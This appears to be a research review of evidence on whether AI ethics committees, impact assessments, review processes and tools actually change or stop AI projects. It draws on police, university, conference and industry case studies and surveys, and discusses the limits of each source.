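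According to the same interviewee, the force shelved the model "partly as a result" of the committee's objections. The coding error alone might have been enough to end it. But the committee had objected even to the flattering figure, so the model would have faced opposition even if nobody had found the error. West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) includes a suggestion to investigate why the model failed, because knowing what doesn't work is also valuable.

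More often, the force changed a project and went ahead. One example is a model that estimates whether a known offender will go on to commit seriously harmful crime. After the committee raised concerns about discrimination, the lab removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found nothing. The briefing papers confirm the change, and a police interviewee said the model lost no accuracy.

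Interviewees gave different accounts of the same model, which shows why interviews need checking. A committee member recalled that the committee had persuaded the lab to leave out data on people who were suspected but not charged. A police or lab interviewee remembered leaving it out because that seemed more ethical at the time. The documents suggest that the original model never used this data. In November 2022 an internal evaluation recommended adding it, and the committee objected. The committee was still seeking assurances after its June 2024 meeting, and the discussions remained open when the study was published that September.

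The committee also seems to have missed a fall in the share of the model's flags that were correct. In tests covering September 2021 to April 2022, only 38 per cent of the people it flagged went on to commit seriously harmful crimes, a lower share than in the first tests. The reported rates imply that about 54 of every 1,000 offenders committed such crimes, and that the model would correctly flag about 41 of them and wrongly flag 66 other people. The model's accuracy was 92 per cent, but this figure was nearly meaningless because a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. The minutes from November 2022 onwards record no comment from the committee on the fall, though the lab later rebuilt the model to address it.

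The 2024/25 annual report of the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, as the committee is now called, gives more recent examples. After members raised concerns about a chatbot for non-emergency calls, the force made it tell callers they weren't talking to a person and let them switch to one. The panel also asked for an algorithm that estimates the risk from stalkers to be developed further and resubmitted. The report credits the panel with these changes but doesn't tally its recommendations.

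The committee may also affect proposals before they reach it. A lab interviewee described warning colleagues that the lab wasn't prepared to defend an idea to the committee in the terms the colleagues had proposed. This is direct evidence that the committee can deter proposals early, but it doesn't show how many ideas were changed or dropped.

### Timing, independence and the power to refuse

| | Amsterdam's Participation Council | West Midlands committee |
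|---|---|---|
| When it first sees a project | About two years into the design of Smart Check | After the lab's scoping work and approval by the force's executives |
| Who sits on it | Benefit recipients and interest groups | Academics, other experts, residents, and representatives of the police and the commissioner |
| Power to refuse | None | None |
| Who can refuse | The alderman and city council | The chief constable, and the commissioner if a project isn't purely operational |

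Neither body was involved at the start. The West Midlands committee is better placed, because it sees some projects while they are still ideas that the lab may never put into use, and it can see them again as they develop. It is weaker after launch. Its terms of reference let it review results, but Oswald and colleagues found no clear procedure for bringing live projects back to the committee. Members also complained that they often didn't know how officers would use a tool. The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *EC Minutes* (2019) list three senior officers among the presenters at a July meeting, which is sensible because a data scientist can't answer for what police do with a score.

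The Participation Council was more independent in the sense that matters most to people on welfare, because some of its members were on welfare themselves. It could also give unsolicited advice. The West Midlands committee meets without the lab's presenters to form its view, and its members are unpaid. But the commissioner appoints most of them with the chief constable's agreement, and the two can jointly remove a member if they reasonably consider it in the public interest. The commissioner's and chief constable's offices also each have a seat. West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) record that Jonathan Jardine, the commissioner's chief executive, was taking over the commissioner's seat.

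The two bodies had equally little formal power to refuse, but their power differed in practice. The Participation Council stopped engaging with the project after six months, and the city went on without it. The council no longer exists. The West Midlands committee meets every three months, and the lab has to return to the same people. One police interviewee complained that tools the lab had built were not being used because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which they didn't need.

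An informal veto like this depends on who is in charge. Committee members told Oswald and colleagues that police staff tend to move on after about two years, often just as they have learned how the process works. A new chief constable could start ignoring the committee without changing its terms.

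## Experiments and before-and-after studies

Amsterdam and West Midlands Police kept good enough records to show how a review can change a system. To learn how often this happens, researchers need many similar cases and something to compare them with. Some have compared projects before and after a review, and others have randomly assigned people to use different tools or instructions. Most of these studies look at academic research or invented scenarios, because these are easier to study than decisions inside companies.

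### Research papers before and after an ethics flag

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main conferences in machine learning. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, for instance over privacy or possible misuse. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether authors change their research after a flag. ICLR suits this question because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

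Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. Of these, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of those papers by comparing titles, authors and abstracts, then checked the best matches by hand, which left 446 papers. For each one, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and assigned the paper to one of five categories.

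| Change after the flag | What the authors did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing visible about the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | Discussed harms or limitations differently, or changed their claims | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | Changed both | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | Changed matters such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | Changed the data, model, tests or experimental design | 5 | 1% |

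Research teams changed the research itself in 76 papers, or 17 per cent. Some removed details that identified people, and others added safety tests or sought approval from a research ethics committee.

A low figure isn't necessarily a bad result, because not every flag calls for a change. Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 cases, and in six the team's practices were already in place before the flag. If a team had obtained consent but forgotten to mention it, adding a sentence would be the right response, but it would probably count as a change of wording.

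The 17 per cent also doesn't measure the effect of flags, because authors revise rejected papers for many reasons and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. If authors also added safety tests or tightened access to their data in 10 per cent of similar unflagged papers, the flags would account for only about 7 percentage points. Researchers should be able to find a comparison group, because flags seem to depend partly on chance. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, so there must be many similar papers that no reviewer flagged.

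Another limit could make flags look less effective than they are. The team couldn't trace 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Some of those projects may have changed too much to recognise, and others probably ended because the research wasn't good enough. But if authors dropped only a tenth of them because of the flag, that would be about 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that changed. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such cases. Their sample also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes to get accepted. The study therefore mostly covers what authors do once their reviewers no longer have power over them.

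The review histories suggest that this power matters. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. They could expect the omission to go unchallenged, because another conference would choose new reviewers who might not notice the same problem.

Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three responded. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip. Another had cut the part that reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, yet described the main criticism as one of presentation. Three accounts are too few to generalise from, but the second shows how hard it is to infer an author's reasons from two versions of a paper.

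Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. This would take little effort and would make it harder to escape a justified objection by submitting to a different conference. They also want an ethics review early enough for authors to change their data collection and experiments.

### Review before the grant arrives

Stanford University already has an early review of this kind, separate from the hospital assessments described above. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before receiving a grant from one of the university's AI institutes. Applicants write a short statement about how their project could harm society, or particular groups within it, and how their design will reduce those risks. After the institute chooses the proposals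 it would like to fund, at least two academics from different fields comment on each one. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. That could mean the researchers found good solutions, or that the panel was reluctant to refuse colleagues.

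The commitments varied widely. One team was designing AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to building tools that assume a teacher is in the room, and to testing them with diverse groups of students. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, and an oppressive employer could use such a system for surveillance. The panel accepted a promise to explain the importance of the system's privacy features in every paper from the project. This is a much weaker safeguard, because such explanations are unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.

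Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. Of the 35, 23 replied, and 58 per cent of them said the process had influenced the design of their project. Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name a specific change, including one who was thinking of making privacy the central research question. Six expected changes but were too early in their projects to name any, and five reported none. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

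The Stanford figure of 58 per cent comes from what researchers said about themselves, while the ICLR figure of 17 per cent comes from other people's comparison of two documents. The gap therefore doesn't show that early review with money at stake works more than three times as well as a flag at a conference. Four of the 16 interviewees (25 per cent) named a change, which is much closer to the ICLR result, but the sample is tiny and they were describing plans as well as completed work.

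The Stanford study also has no control group and no record of what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a few participants had applied partly because of the ethics review. People from outside the panel conducted the interviews, but the team that designed the process produced the evaluation.

The best argument for early review is that researchers can still act on the advice. The researcher who had already collected the data couldn't, and many ICLR authors are in the same position by the time a reviewer flags their paper. The funder's power may not last, however. Once the grant has arrived, a researcher could forget a commitment, just as ICLR authors abandoned their concessions after rejection. The panel planned to check projects each year through their grant reports, but the evaluation came too soon to show whether researchers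 kept their commitments. Someone could now find out by comparing the commitments with the papers that followed, much as Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper.

By November 2024, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and scholars who work on the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). If the available safeguards are too weak for the risk, the panel tells the researchers why it believes the benefits don't outweigh the risks, then informs the funder. The submission doesn't include a count of these cases.

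It does describe a team whose algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic could also help someone design a poison. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, judged the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. This led the panel to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. People who only want approval don't usually come back with more questions, so the case is good evidence that a review can engage researchers, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

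However, one medical researcher complained to Bernstein and colleagues that the process hadn't helped with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's positives outweighed its negatives.

### A code of ethics and developers' choices

A control group would remove much of the doubt about what people would have done anyway. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) used one to test a much simpler intervention, showing developers the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The experiment is old and covers software in general, but it is still relevant because many organisations rely on written principles.

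The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations based on real dilemmas, such as how much data to collect about users or whether to take a company's source code home on a personal hard drive.

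The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this result. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether the students opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page, and the result was the same without the two who did neither.

The experiment doesn't show that codes are useless, partly because the control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so it tested only whether a code adds anything to a general reminder to behave well. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the situation about user data, 15 of the 29 students with the code chose the second option, compared with 12 of the 34 without it. Among professionals, the figures were 29 of 49 and 26 of 56. Students and professionals were both more likely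 to choose that option if they had the code, but with 11 situations to compare, a few differences like this would be expected by chance. Several earlier studies in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to build it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of well-known scandals may influence them more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign students to be reminded of the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

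The choices in the questionnaire also had no consequences for participants, whereas a developer who refuses to write cheating software at work might lose their job. If a code of ethics has any effect, it may be to give that developer something to show a manager, which a questionnaire completed alone can't detect.

### Tools that help people notice harms

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows people possible harms of a new AI feature while they are writing its prompt. Someone who writes a prompt in an afternoon is unlikely to complete a long form about harms. The tool displays news reports about AI failures that may be relevant to the prompt, and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the feature, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. Users can edit these suggestions and add their own. A simpler version is called Farsight Lite.

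The 42 participants first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms of a feature that shortens emails. Each then used one of three aids to think about a feature that detects toxic text. The aids were Farsight, Farsight Lite, and a document that combined Microsoft's guidance on harms with a published list of types of harm, and 14 people used each. Finally, all participants listed harms without help again, for a feature that summarises articles. The researchers assigned the aids at random, except that they had to allow for how long each person was available.

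People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms on their second list than on their first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3 more. The group with the document listed slightly fewer, perhaps because reading it had tired some of them. Nobody had help with the second list, so users of the new tools seem to have learned something, though they were tested within the same hour.

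At first, most participants started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started from who would use the feature and for what. One participant first thought about protecting the company, and later about the people using its product. The document also encouraged this shift, but less strongly than Farsight.

The longer lists were not clearly better. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used, and the average ratings didn't change significantly. The ratings are not very reliable, though, because the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

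That disagreement is a problem for frameworks that rely on such ratings, including NIST's and the Council of Europe's. If experienced raters can't agree about an email tool, a committee's risk rating may depend heavily on who attends.

Noticing more harms can lead to a better decision, but doesn't always. If the imaginary city's team listed nine harms instead of six, the extra three might include an eviction caused by a delayed payment, which could change the whole project. Or all three might be minor and only make the list take longer to read. Some participants in the Farsight experiment volunteered ideas for safeguards, such as letting people appeal if the software removed their posts. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing. But the features were examples supplied by the researchers, so no participant had a product to change or cancel.

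Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so a new version of the tool would probably produce longer and more relevant lists of suggestions, but this wouldn't make its users more willing to act on them.

### Tools for writing assessments

In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) ran a more realistic test by having people assess the impact of their own projects. They designed a 16-question template with help from industry researchers and impact assessment experts. Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company then tried it for a week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and their answers ranged from 147 to 1,312 words.

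The interns gave the template an average of 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects, but only 3.67 for helping them prepare mitigations. One intern was working on technology to assist blind people and had assumed that it could do no harm. After completing the template, the intern saw some unintended consequences and planned to change the design. Assessments should produce this kind of result, but the change was still only a plan when the study ended. The study also had no comparison group, so spending an hour thinking about the effects without the template might have worked as well.

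All 15 interns would recommend the template to other researchers, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. Many found it too long. One said they would complete it with a proper incentive, such as a team meeting to discuss it. Similarly, in the Stanford review, 37 per cent of the surveyed researchers whose proposals had passed without further questions would take part again only if they had to. A voluntary form will mostly attract people who already care about the subject.

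Bogucka and colleagues designed a report template with AI practitioners and compliance experts, then tested what readers thought of it. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared two reports on the same system, an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings to improve the meetings. One report used the new template and the other followed the typical structure of existing assessments. Participants rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and rated both reports as easy to navigate.

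The design of the comparison favoured the new template. The two reports had nearly the same content, but the older format had no list of benefits, and one of the 12 statements that participants rated was that the report lists realistic potential benefits. Two of the researchers had also compiled the new report from the developers' answers. The test therefore shows that readers liked the new report, but not that an ordinary product team would write a better assessment with this template.

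The 13 readers were not asked whether the company should release the app, which watches employees in meetings. One practitioner said that the report's references to the EU's AI Act were convincing evidence that the app was high-risk, so a template may affect how people classify a system and therefore how much review it gets. Bogucka and colleagues also cite a 2023 classroom study by Johnson and Heidari, in which students played different roles in an organisation and used three assessment templates. The choice of template influenced how risky the students thought an AI system was and whom they held responsible for potential harm.

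### Could an organisation randomise real decisions?

None of these studies randomly assigned real proposals to different kinds of review. The experiments on the code of ethics and Farsight used random assignment, but participants made hypothetical decisions or none at all. The studies of ICLR papers, Stanford grants and interns' projects involved real work but had no control group. Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025, call for more long-term studies of responsible AI tools in real workplaces. Such studies would show whether people keep their promises, though it would still be hard to tell what they would have done without the tool.

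An organisation that can't exempt any proposal from review could still randomise how it reviews them. For example, every project team could have a review before launch, and a randomly chosen half could also have one while their project is still an idea. The organisation could then compare how many projects it cancelled or redesigned in each group, and how the launched projects affected people. Since nobody knows whether the extra review is worth the time, it would be hard to argue that either group was treated unfairly.

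Stanford could learn something about the effect of additional review even without random assignment. Its panel members score their concern about each proposal from 1 to 5, and the chairs use these scores to help decide which researchers have to respond. Proposals just above and just below the cut-off should be fairly similar, so later differences between them would mostly reflect the additional review.

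The main obstacle for Stanford is that it reviews too few projects. If 17 per cent of projects change their methods after an ordinary review, as in the ICLR study, and an earlier review doubles this to 34 per cent, a randomised trial would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large an increase. The total of about 200 is more than Stanford reviewed in the first four years of its programme. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme handled over 450 cases in the year to June 2026, so it could fill both groups in about six months.

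## What practitioners report and why AI projects are dropped

Until an organisation runs a trial like that, evidence on why AI projects end has to come from public records of abandoned systems and from the people who worked on them. These two sources point to different reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compared 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents with 17 cases that practitioners described in a survey. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, played a part in 81 of the 91 database cases but in only 3 of the 17 survey cases. Development problems, such as unsuitable data or poor model performance, were the most common factor in the survey, playing a part in 14 of the 17 cases.

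Much of this gap comes from how a case gets into each source. The database, the AIAAIC Repository, relies on public reports, so a system usually appears there after somebody has complained that it did harm. In 77 of the 91 cases, the organisation abandoned the system after deploying it. A project that a team drops early because the data are useless harms nobody and makes no news. If a company dropped 95 projects before launch for practical reasons and another five after public scandals, the database would probably contain only those five, all apparently dropped for ethical reasons.

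The survey reached 28 practitioners, mostly through professional networks and mailing lists. They described 12 projects their organisations had abandoned, only one at the deployment stage. Half had ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data. Several were also internal tools with little potential to hurt anyone, such as one that would summarise notifications for software engineers. Even a conscientious team would rarely drop a tool like that for ethical reasons.

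The reasons given for dropping an AI system also depend on who reports them. Developers know a system's budget, which journalists seldom see, but may never meet the critics who talk to journalists. Amsterdam's Smart Check could be classed as dropped because of bias, weak results or politics, depending on who described it. Stanford University's language model Alpaca drew criticism over misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

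Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the survey is tiny. If the 17 cases were a random sample, the true share involving ethical concerns could be between about 4 and 43 per cent, still far below the database's 89 per cent. But they were not a random sample, so the survey can't show how often companies in general drop AI projects for ethical reasons.

Five of the 17 projects went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have dropped them. The table separates these from the 12 that ended. A project can appear in several rows.

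| Factor | 12 abandoned projects | 5 projects that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Development problems | 11 | 3 |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 8 | 1 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff or others | 6 | 2 |
| Ethical concerns | 3 | 0 |
| Legal concerns | 1 | 0 |

All three projects with ethical concerns also had development problems, so ethical concerns alone may not have been enough to stop any of them. The columns differ most in organisational reasons. Perhaps a project can continue despite technical trouble and a lack of money as long as somebody senior still wants it, but five cases are too few to rely on.

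In one of the five, a practitioner warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might produce made-up details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". This is only the practitioner's account, and the client may have had staff who would check every lease.

Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Few of these decisions seem to have gone through an assessment, so the survey can't show whether assessments work. Four respondents had trouble finding reliable correct answers to train or test a model against, and two of them reached the training or evaluation stage before stopping. An assessment that asked about the data at the start might have saved those two the work.

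### Pressure from outside

Governments leave more evidence than companies do when they cancel a system. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned automated systems. They recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so the same case can count towards more than one factor in the table.

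| Factor | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

Even in this public record, governments cited doubts about whether a system worked more than twice as often as their own concerns about privacy or bias. This matches the survey of practitioners more closely than the incident database does. It also supports the complaint that assessment forms give too little space to evidence of benefit, since a lack of such evidence is apparently the weakness most likely to end a system.

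Of the 61 cases, 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the police may never have used. Governments cancelled the other 43 systems, 31 of them after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The 31 late cancellations often involved pressure from outside the organisation, with critical media coverage playing a part in 17 and a legal challenge or government review in 18.

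Redden and colleagues have no separate category for internal impact assessments, but this doesn't mean that assessments never mattered. An assessment that raised doubts about effectiveness would presumably count in the first row of the table. The critical government reviews came mostly from oversight bodies such as inspectors general and privacy commissioners. In one case that comes close to what an assessment is supposed to do, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to examine a system for predicting burglaries during a trial, and their review informed the state's decision not to adopt it.

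Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms run by companies and governments. They classed 24 of the algorithms as abandoned by the time of the study, counting a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. This share doesn't show how often campaigns succeed in general, because they chose cases that were varied and well documented.

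Most of the abandoned systems were dropped by their owners rather than ended by a court ruling or a new law, but the owners were under pressure. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted the risk of child abuse or neglect. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool, and after a US senator had asked the department about racial bias. The timing strongly suggests that the publicity mattered, but officials may already have had doubts.

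Legal challenges took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut the budgets of people who received care at home. Their legal team spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before securing a settlement. Algorithms in consumer products were dropped more quickly than those that public bodies used. Consumers could usually see that something was wrong and complain online, while the people affected by public bodies' algorithms often didn't know about them.

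Publishing plans early can make this pressure start sooner. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public learned of it, so objectors could only try to end it. In Missouri, because the state had announced its plans in advance, legal aid groups and researchers were able to work with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients. A published impact assessment gives outsiders the same opportunity, which is a good argument for Canada's rule that departments publish their results before launch.

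These records may make assessments look worse than they are, because they leave out a benefits department that drops a scoring model after a review but include one that skips the review and wrongly accuses 500 people.

The records can also make an ending look more final than it is. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a product that predicts where crime will happen, the company changed its name within about a month and kept doing business elsewhere. Chappidi and Singh excluded many database entries because the owner had brought the system back or had only altered it. Several of their survey respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. An assessment that concludes "not now" should state what would have to change before the project resumes, so that it doesn't return with the same flaws.

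### How common assessments are

The lack of a formal process in the practitioner survey may be typical. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO examined what companies disclose about their use of AI. *Responsible AI in practice*, Altiorem's summary of the 2025 findings, reports that only 13 per cent of the 2,972 companies studied, across 11 sectors, aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. Thomson Reuters reports that 72 per cent of companies conducted no assessments for AI, and fewer than one in ten assessed ethical or human rights effects.

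These figures measure what companies disclose, so a bank that reviews every model thoroughly but publishes nothing would look the same as one that reviews nothing. The figures could also overstate what companies do, since a company can announce a policy that its product teams ignore. The true share of companies that carry out assessments may well be higher than 28 per cent, but the share that carries out good ones is unknown.

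The more than 60 companies that Berrick consulted give a more favourable picture, because many belonged to the Future of Privacy Forum's network and already had staff working on the subject. They could speak anonymously, which probably made them more candid about their difficulties. Berrick writes that an assessment can be a "compass" for deciding whether to build or buy an AI product. But business units may resist when risk managers recommend restrictions, and companies then rely more on senior staff to settle the matter.

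Many of these companies now use a matrix that sorts proposed uses by risk and benefit, but they have no shared rule for when a high-risk use must go to someone more senior. One company could therefore send a product to its chief executive while another, which rates the product the same, leaves the decision to the team that wants to launch it.

### What staff say about the process

Practitioners are lukewarm about the frameworks they have. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the findings with four industry experts. Most survey respondents rated the effectiveness of their organisation's responsible AI methods at the middle of a five-point scale. About half of the respondents worked in software development generally and only about a quarter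 in both software and AI, so some may have been rating methods they seldom used.

Two thirds of respondents considered it important or extremely critical to work across disciplines, yet about 30 per cent never worked with experts in fields such as ethics or law on AI projects. Interviewees also described strong personal values but said economic pressure sometimes prevented them from acting on those values.

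*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) is a more detailed study of whom AI teams consult and why. The researchers first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. The documents recommend involving people outside the development team for several reasons, including to anticipate harms and to give those affected some power over what gets built. The researchers then surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They asked mostly about a specific system the person had worked on, which makes it harder for people to describe good intentions instead of what they did.

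Teams mainly wanted to make a product that customers would use. While 58 per cent of respondents involved people to understand their needs, only 11 per cent did so to give a say to those the system would affect. In line with these aims, typical users took part in 58 per cent of cases. The general public took part in 4 per cent, although 28 per cent of respondents said their system affected the public. Affected people who didn't use the system took part in 11 per cent of cases, although 32 per cent of respondents said their system affected such people. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve either group when they expected the system to affect it.

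A team that has spoken only to customers can still complete the part of an assessment on harms to other people, but its answers will be guesses. It will also be guessing about benefits to those people, since a customer's satisfaction with a tenant-screening tool doesn't show what tenants think of it.

Teams also tended to involve outsiders too late for them to question a system's purpose. They most often did so through prototype and usability tests, after choosing what to build. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's objective with users or affected people. Nearly all said their own management or a customer's had imposed it. Three used outsiders' views to check whether the objective was worth pursuing.

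One interviewee warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers were interested only in the company's reputation. The interviewee summed up their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". The same person felt pressure to get outsiders to give the answers managers wanted. If this is common, a review body can receive a form that reports a consultation without learning what people objected to.

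These accounts come from people who volunteered for an interview and mostly saw themselves as mediators between outsiders and the business. Their managers might describe the same meetings differently. Another weakness is that 99 of the 130 survey respondents came from a paid online panel. Kallina and colleagues couldn't filter the panel for AI practitioners directly, so they relied on screening questions.

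### Ethics staff without authority

Older interviews help explain why so many practitioners wanted formal reviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations. The interviews took place in late 2019, before most current laws and standards. Eleven of the interviewees did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most commonly, their organisations acted only when the media or regulators pushed them. In several cases, management set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for launch.

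Some staff who had no rule to cite used the fear of exposure instead, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, found out. This tactic works best for harms that would make a good news story. A model that wrongly delays thousands of small payments by a few days might never interest a reporter.

By 2022, large technology companies had more people with "ethics" or "responsible AI" in their job titles, but those people often couldn't delay a launch. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found that product managers controlled the time and money, and that launch dates took priority. Companies also rewarded staff for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, which an ethics review could put at risk but not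 help them meet.

An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to find evidence that slowing its product down would cost less than the harm it prevented. The evidence had to be almost as concrete as a prediction of the future, and the intern never saw any that met this standard. The company didn't require such proof for faster growth. Frequent reorganisations made the work harder because ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done. The intern's team had three bosses in three months.

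Objecting was a personal risk for ethics staff. One interviewee said that calling loudly for more restraint was risky because it "was not built into the process". Another left a company after realising that the job could mean telling a team to cancel a product just before launch, with no protection from the consequences. Staff reported better experiences when teams consulted them early, while the design could still change. They wanted management to make early reviews compulsory and to give ethics staff the authority to require changes.

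A director who worked on automated products told Ali and colleagues that there had never been any need to consult the company's fairness team, because launches already went through review and ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias, although the director's own products may have been fine. If surveyed, directors and ethics staff at this company would give different accounts of how well its process worked.

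Many of the more than 150 people whom Ali and colleagues contacted declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals could have excluded the worst cases or left a sample weighted towards people with grievances. Conditions have also changed since the study. Microsoft, for example, now puts hundreds of cases a year through its Sensitive Uses review.

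### Do commercial incentives decide anyway?

Many of these accounts support the cynical view that commercial incentives determine what gets built and the assessment form merely records the decision. Managers choose the objective, set the launch date and pay the reviewers. They can also override objections, as happened in the five survey cases. Even at Stanford's hospitals, where the assessment is unusually thorough, the stated reasons for refusal were mostly cost and the number of patients.

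Incentives also stop projects. Lack of money, time or expertise contributed to half of the 12 project abandonments in Chappidi and Singh's survey. An assessment can make use of this by estimating the cost of harms that nobody had budgeted for. Suppose the imaginary city expects its housing benefit model to save €200,000 a year, but the assessment shows that running it would cost €80,000 and handling appeals another €150,000. The finance director may cancel it on cost alone, without considering the applicants. Chappidi and Singh recommend making such costs explicit for much the same reason.

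This only works if the organisation has to pay for the harm. Mistaken evictions would count against the model in the city's budget only if the city had to compensate the families. Otherwise the model still looks profitable, and an appeal to its finances gives the city no reason to stop using it. Laws and lawsuits matter partly because they move some of the cost back to whoever caused the harm. Only 28 per cent of the practitioners in Kallina and colleagues' survey involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked legal compliance as one of their most important reasons.

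Defenders of assessments also argue that a compulsory review gives staff a recognised ground for objecting. Consider an analyst in a benefits department who thinks a model will hurt people with irregular wages. Without a review, the analyst has to interrupt a project the director likes, and may look disloyal. With one, the analyst's job includes stating honestly on the form who might be harmed. The director can still approve the model, but the objection will be on file.

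There is some evidence for this. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described the problem that a compulsory review should solve. So did the developers in Kawakami and colleagues' study who saw flaws in fraud models but had no regular occasion to raise them. The most direct example is the West Midlands police data lab, where knowing that they would have to face the ethics committee helped a member of staff object to colleagues' idea before the committee had seen it.

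But most of this evidence is about how hard it is for staff to object without a process and what they believe would help, not whether their objections succeed once a process exists. The companies Berrick consulted do have a process, and their business units still resist restrictions. The dispute then goes to someone more senior, who may have the same incentives as the team. A form could even weaken an objection if managers treat a concern as dealt with once somebody has written it down.

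If incentives alone decide which projects are dropped, a compulsory review should stop only those that turn out to be bad business. If having a recognised ground for objecting also matters, companies should sometimes drop or change projects that would have made money. Google's refusal to build a lending model and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra look like examples of this. Both companies could instead have been protecting their reputations, which are worth money, but if every refusal is explained as self-interest, no evidence could show that a review mattered.

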